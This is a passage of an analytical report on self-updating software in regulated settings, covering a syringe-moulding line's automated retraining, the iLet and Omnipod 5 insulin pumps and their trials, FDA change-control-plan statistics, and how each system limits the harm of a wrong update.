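The third stage adds the automatic update procedure, which checks the input data, the range of the new version's outputs and its quality figures. The new version becomes a candidate for live use only if the process is within specification and quality has improved. Müller and colleagues don't mention the statistical margin that such a rule needs.

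It is less clear whether any version has gone live without a person verifying it. The article places the software at stage 3 of ISPE's adaptiveness scale from the start and says that the planned fourth stage would raise it to stage 4. In ISPE's 2022 maturity model, stage 3 still includes a manual verification step. If that step checks each new version, the line has so far had a static model with automated retraining and does not yet have a fully dynamic system. The newer ISPE guide may separate the stages differently, but the description of stage 3 ("considered for the live system") doesn't settle the question.

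### What the production figures prove

Output rose by 5%, and its variation across shifts fell by 30%. The machine also had fewer stops of under ten minutes for manual changes, though the article doesn't give a number. Müller and colleagues attribute the improvement to faster and more consistent reactions to small changes, and conclude that the case "has proved" that dynamic models can help reduce disturbances.

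That conclusion is too strong. The article doesn't specify which project stage the figures come from, so they could come from a period when a person accepted every recommendation. It also doesn't give the lengths of the periods compared or include a comparison line without the software. If the team introduced the tool after a period of low output, output would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. Operators may also have improved because the project made them pay closer attention to the machine.

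A more basic problem is that the company introduced advice and learning at the same time, so a frozen model that recommended good settings might have delivered the same 5% improvement. To measure what learning added, the company could freeze one version, let another keep learning, and alternate between them every few days for several months, with the same limits and operators. The difference in output would estimate its benefit, which the company needs to weigh against the risks of learning.

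The size of the improvement also depends on whether the 30% refers to the standard deviation or the variance. Suppose shifts produce 100,000 syringes on average, with a standard deviation of 2,000. A 30% fall in the standard deviation would bring it to 1,400. A 30% fall in the variance would lower the standard deviation only to about 1,670, which is little more than half the improvement.

The figures measure efficiency, not whether the learning was safe for patients. Product quality depended on the inspection of every syringe, which the company left unchanged. For this reason, Müller and colleagues judge that the software has no direct impact on product quality. They also suggest that AI that only adds to existing controls may fall outside the critical uses covered by draft Annex 22.

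An inspector might not accept this argument for the syringe line because, according to the same article, the tool affects critical process parameters and quality attributes. Inspection reduces the effect of a bad setting but doesn't remove it. Suppose the line makes 100,000 syringes a day, 1% are defective, and inspection catches 99.9% of the defective ones. One defective syringe then gets through each day. If a bad update raises the defect rate to 4%, four get through, even though inspection works as well as before. Inspection also catches only the kinds of defect it was designed to find. A new setting might, for example, leave stress in the plastic that causes cracks months later.

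The project also provides no evidence on how the controls work in a failure. Müller and colleagues describe a plausible design, but they report no case in which the software rejected a harmful version, a trigger stopped the learning or a fallback took over. Such cases may have occurred without being reported, or the process may never have needed these controls.

### Insulin pumps that adapt to one patient

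People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the body over time and can become dangerous within hours or days, while too much can cause unconsciousness within hours. An automated system reads a glucose sensor under the skin every five minutes and adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. Two systems on the US market, the iLet and the Omnipod 5, also change how they dose as they collect data on the wearer.

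**The iLet**, an insulin pump system made by Beta Bionics, needs only the user's body weight to start. It then adapts the background dose it gives throughout the day, the extra insulin it gives when glucose is high, and the doses for meals. Users don't count carbohydrates. They enter each meal as breakfast, lunch or dinner and say whether it is their usual size, larger or smaller. The system learns how much insulin each kind of meal needs from glucose levels in the hours after earlier ones. It cannot change the target glucose level, which the user selects from a few options.

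**The Omnipod 5**, made by Insulet, adapts less. It delivers insulin from a disposable pod worn on the skin, which the user replaces at least every three days. The system estimates the user's total daily insulin from recent deliveries and uses the estimate to set a new background rate when the next pod starts. While a pod is in use, the system predicts glucose an hour ahead and delivers more or less insulin than that rate. The user still enters the carbohydrates in a meal, and the system doesn't change the ratio used to convert them into a dose.

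The Omnipod 5 limits the effect of a wrong estimate in several ways. It caps automatic insulin delivery and suspends it when the sensor reads below 60 milligrams of glucose per decilitre. If sensor readings stop arriving, it uses the learned rate or the rate that the user and doctor have set for manual operation, whichever is lower. This is a good fallback because, for a few hours, slightly too little insulin is less dangerous than too much.

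Whether either system counts as machine learning depends on the definition. Both pumps re-estimate a few quantities using rules that engineers wrote, which most engineers would call adaptive control, and neither trains a neural network on the wearer's data. Both are still dynamic for the purposes of this report, because the same glucose reading can lead to a different dose next month without anyone approving the change.

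FDA cleared the Omnipod 5 in January 2022, eleven months before Congress wrote predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) into law in section 515C, so the permission to adapt can't have come from that section. FDA reviewed the rule for adapting as part of the device's design, much as it might review a formula that sets a dose by body weight. This route suits a rule that stays fixed while a few numbers change, but it would be hard to use for a model whose whole function can change.

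### The insulin trials

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, New England Journal of Medicine, 2022) reports the main iLet trial. *Multicenter Trial of a Tubeless, On-Body Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Brown, Forlenza and colleagues, Diabetes Care, 2021) reports on the Omnipod 5. The main measure in the table, HbA1c, reflects average blood glucose over the previous two to three months, and lower is generally better for these patients.

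| | iLet | Omnipod 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised, against usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor | One group, compared with its own earlier results |
| Participants | 219 with the iLet, 107 with usual treatment | 112 children and 128 adolescents and adults |
| Length | 13 weeks | Two weeks of usual treatment, then three months with the system |
| HbA1c | From 7.9% to 7.3%; unchanged at 7.7% with usual treatment | From 7.67% to 6.99% in children and from 7.16% to 6.78% in the older group |
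| Severe low glucose | 17.7 events per 100 participant-years, against 10.8 with usual treatment | Three events, which the researchers did not attribute to a malfunction |

The iLet trial gives stronger evidence of benefit than the Omnipod 5 trial. People often look after themselves better when they join a study, which could account for part of the improvement in the Omnipod 5 trial. The comparison group in the iLet trial had the same reason to improve but did not. After adjustment, HbA1c was 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet (95% interval 0.3 to 0.6).

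The safety result is less certain. Over 13 weeks, the two rates of severe low glucose work out to about ten events with the iLet and three with usual treatment, in groups of very different size. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), but there were too few events to rule out a real increase. The time participants spent at very low glucose was no worse with the iLet.

These trials are also useful to designers of learning systems because each device learned separately from its own wearer. The iLet trial therefore amounted to 219 learning runs under real conditions, each starting from little more than the wearer's body weight. An Omnipod 5 user who changed pods every three days went through about 30 updates in three months. The syringe project's results, by contrast, come from a single line. The insulin trials are too short to show whether learned doses go wrong over several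 years, and people who volunteer for a trial may respond to alarms more reliably than other users.

Like the syringe project, the trials tested automation and adaptation together. A system that adjusted insulin every five minutes from fixed settings might have achieved much of the improvement. Researchers could test this by freezing the learned settings for half the users after a month and later comparing the two groups.

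### How many devices have an authorised plan

Few AI-enabled devices yet have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the maker plans updates in advance. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) counted these devices in FDA's databases for *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. They found that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a PCCP, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

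The share of newly authorised AI-enabled devices with a predetermined change control plan seems to be rising. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025) lists 15 such devices up to the end of 2024, which would leave about 28 for 2025. The consultancy Innolitics similarly counted 30 plans among 295 clearances in 2025. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports 335 authorisations in 2025 and 461 in the previous two years. On these figures, the share with a plan rose from about 3% in 2023 and 2024 to 8% in 2025, although the studies used slightly different lists of devices.

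Most manufacturers still seem to update their devices by seeking a new authorisation. FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries up to June 2026, and a new version gets a separate entry if it goes through its own submission. When Alshahrani grouped entries by manufacturer and product name, 1,195 devices remained. Roughly 400 entries therefore appear to be further authorisations of products already on the list, about ten times the number of devices with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

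Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers haven't yet been identified. One likely barrier is that a maker has to foresee the change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, an article on EU rules, notes that this is often impossible for innovative AI devices. It also reports that the cost of a new assessment often leads makers in Europe to sell static models. But low use isn't necessarily a problem, because a maker whose software still works well after two years may have no significant change to plan.

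The public figures don't show how many of the 43 plans allow automatic updates. Each plan should specify this, but FDA staff did not include how a change takes effect in their list of what the public summary should contain. They listed the planned changes, the testing, the performance requirements and how users will be informed. Even this recommended information is often missing. Among the authorised plans, 90% had a public list of modifications, 83% a protocol and 72% an impact assessment.

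The number of plans that allow automatic updates may well be very small. When FDA published its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use. That description fits the insulin pumps only if their adaptive control doesn't count as AI. FDA has since authorised more plans, so it may no longer be accurate.

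### Two authorised plans

SleepStageML, made by Beacon Biosignals and cleared by FDA in December 2023, is software that identifies stages of sleep from recordings of brain activity. Its plan for changes is broad. According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, the public summary allows changes to signal preparation, the machine-learning model, the processing of its results and the signal quality check, as long as they serve to improve sleep staging. That covers nearly every step from the recording to the result, so the acceptance tests in the protocol are the main limit on change.

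*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an actual update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without surgery. The updated version had to meet the same statistical requirements for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also compared the two versions' performance in subgroups, to confirm that the new version was not worse than the previous one by more than an allowed margin.

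This is a sound procedure for one update. Over many updates, performance in the subgroups could still decline gradually unless the developers also compare it with the original device's. Fibresolve doesn't learn in use, however. The developers replaced one locked model with another after testing, so the update shows that a PCCP can work for planned retraining but is no evidence about software that releases its own versions.

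### Comparing the cases

The four systems differ most in what stands between a wrong output and harm:

| | Syringe line | iLet | Omnipod 5 | Fibresolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What limits the effect of an error | Validated ranges and inspection of every syringe | Dosing rules, alarms and the user | Delivery caps, automatic suspension, alarms and the user | The doctor who makes the diagnosis |
| How fast feedback arrives | Soon after moulding | Glucose every five minutes; the full effect of a dose takes hours | As for the iLet | Only once a patient's diagnosis is confirmed |
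| How much the model may change | Settings stay in range; no published limit on the model itself | Several dosing quantities | Mainly one estimate of daily insulin | Changes named in the plan that pass its tests |
| What stops it | The article proposes a stable model or fixed rules | The user has to switch to another way of taking insulin | The user can switch to manual mode | A version that fails its tests is not released |

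The syringe line can use a model that is fairly free to adapt because most bad syringes end up as scrap, and the company loses only plastic and machine time. An insulin dose cannot be taken back, so the pumps rely on small doses, frequent measurements and a narrow form of learning. The Omnipod 5 limits learning the most. Engineers can work through what happens if its one main estimate is twice or half what it should be, which they could not do for every weight in a network.

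The systems that adapt by themselves also differ from Fibresolve in that they get feedback automatically. An insulin pump records how much insulin it gave, and a glucose sensor measures the effect the same day. Diagnostic software such as Fibresolve has no automatic source of right answers. This may be one reason automatic learning is rare among AI devices, since about three-quarters of the authorisations on FDA's list are in radiology, where someone usually has to establish the right answer separately. Four systems are too few to prove the pattern, but it is consistent with the requirement that a dynamic system be able to retrain without outside information.

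A system can learn the wrong dose even with fast feedback. Suppose an Omnipod 5 user needs 40 units of insulin a day, and a badly seated pod leaks a quarter of what it delivers. To keep glucose on target, the system has to deliver about 53 units, and it records all 53 as insulin the user needed. Its estimate of daily need rises, and the new background rate takes effect with the next pod, which doesn't leak. The system adjusts delivery every five minutes, so it will deliver less as glucose falls, which limits the danger, and later pods will correct the estimate. But the sensor gave accurate readings throughout, so a trigger that looks only for missing or impossible data would not have stopped the system from learning from the leak.
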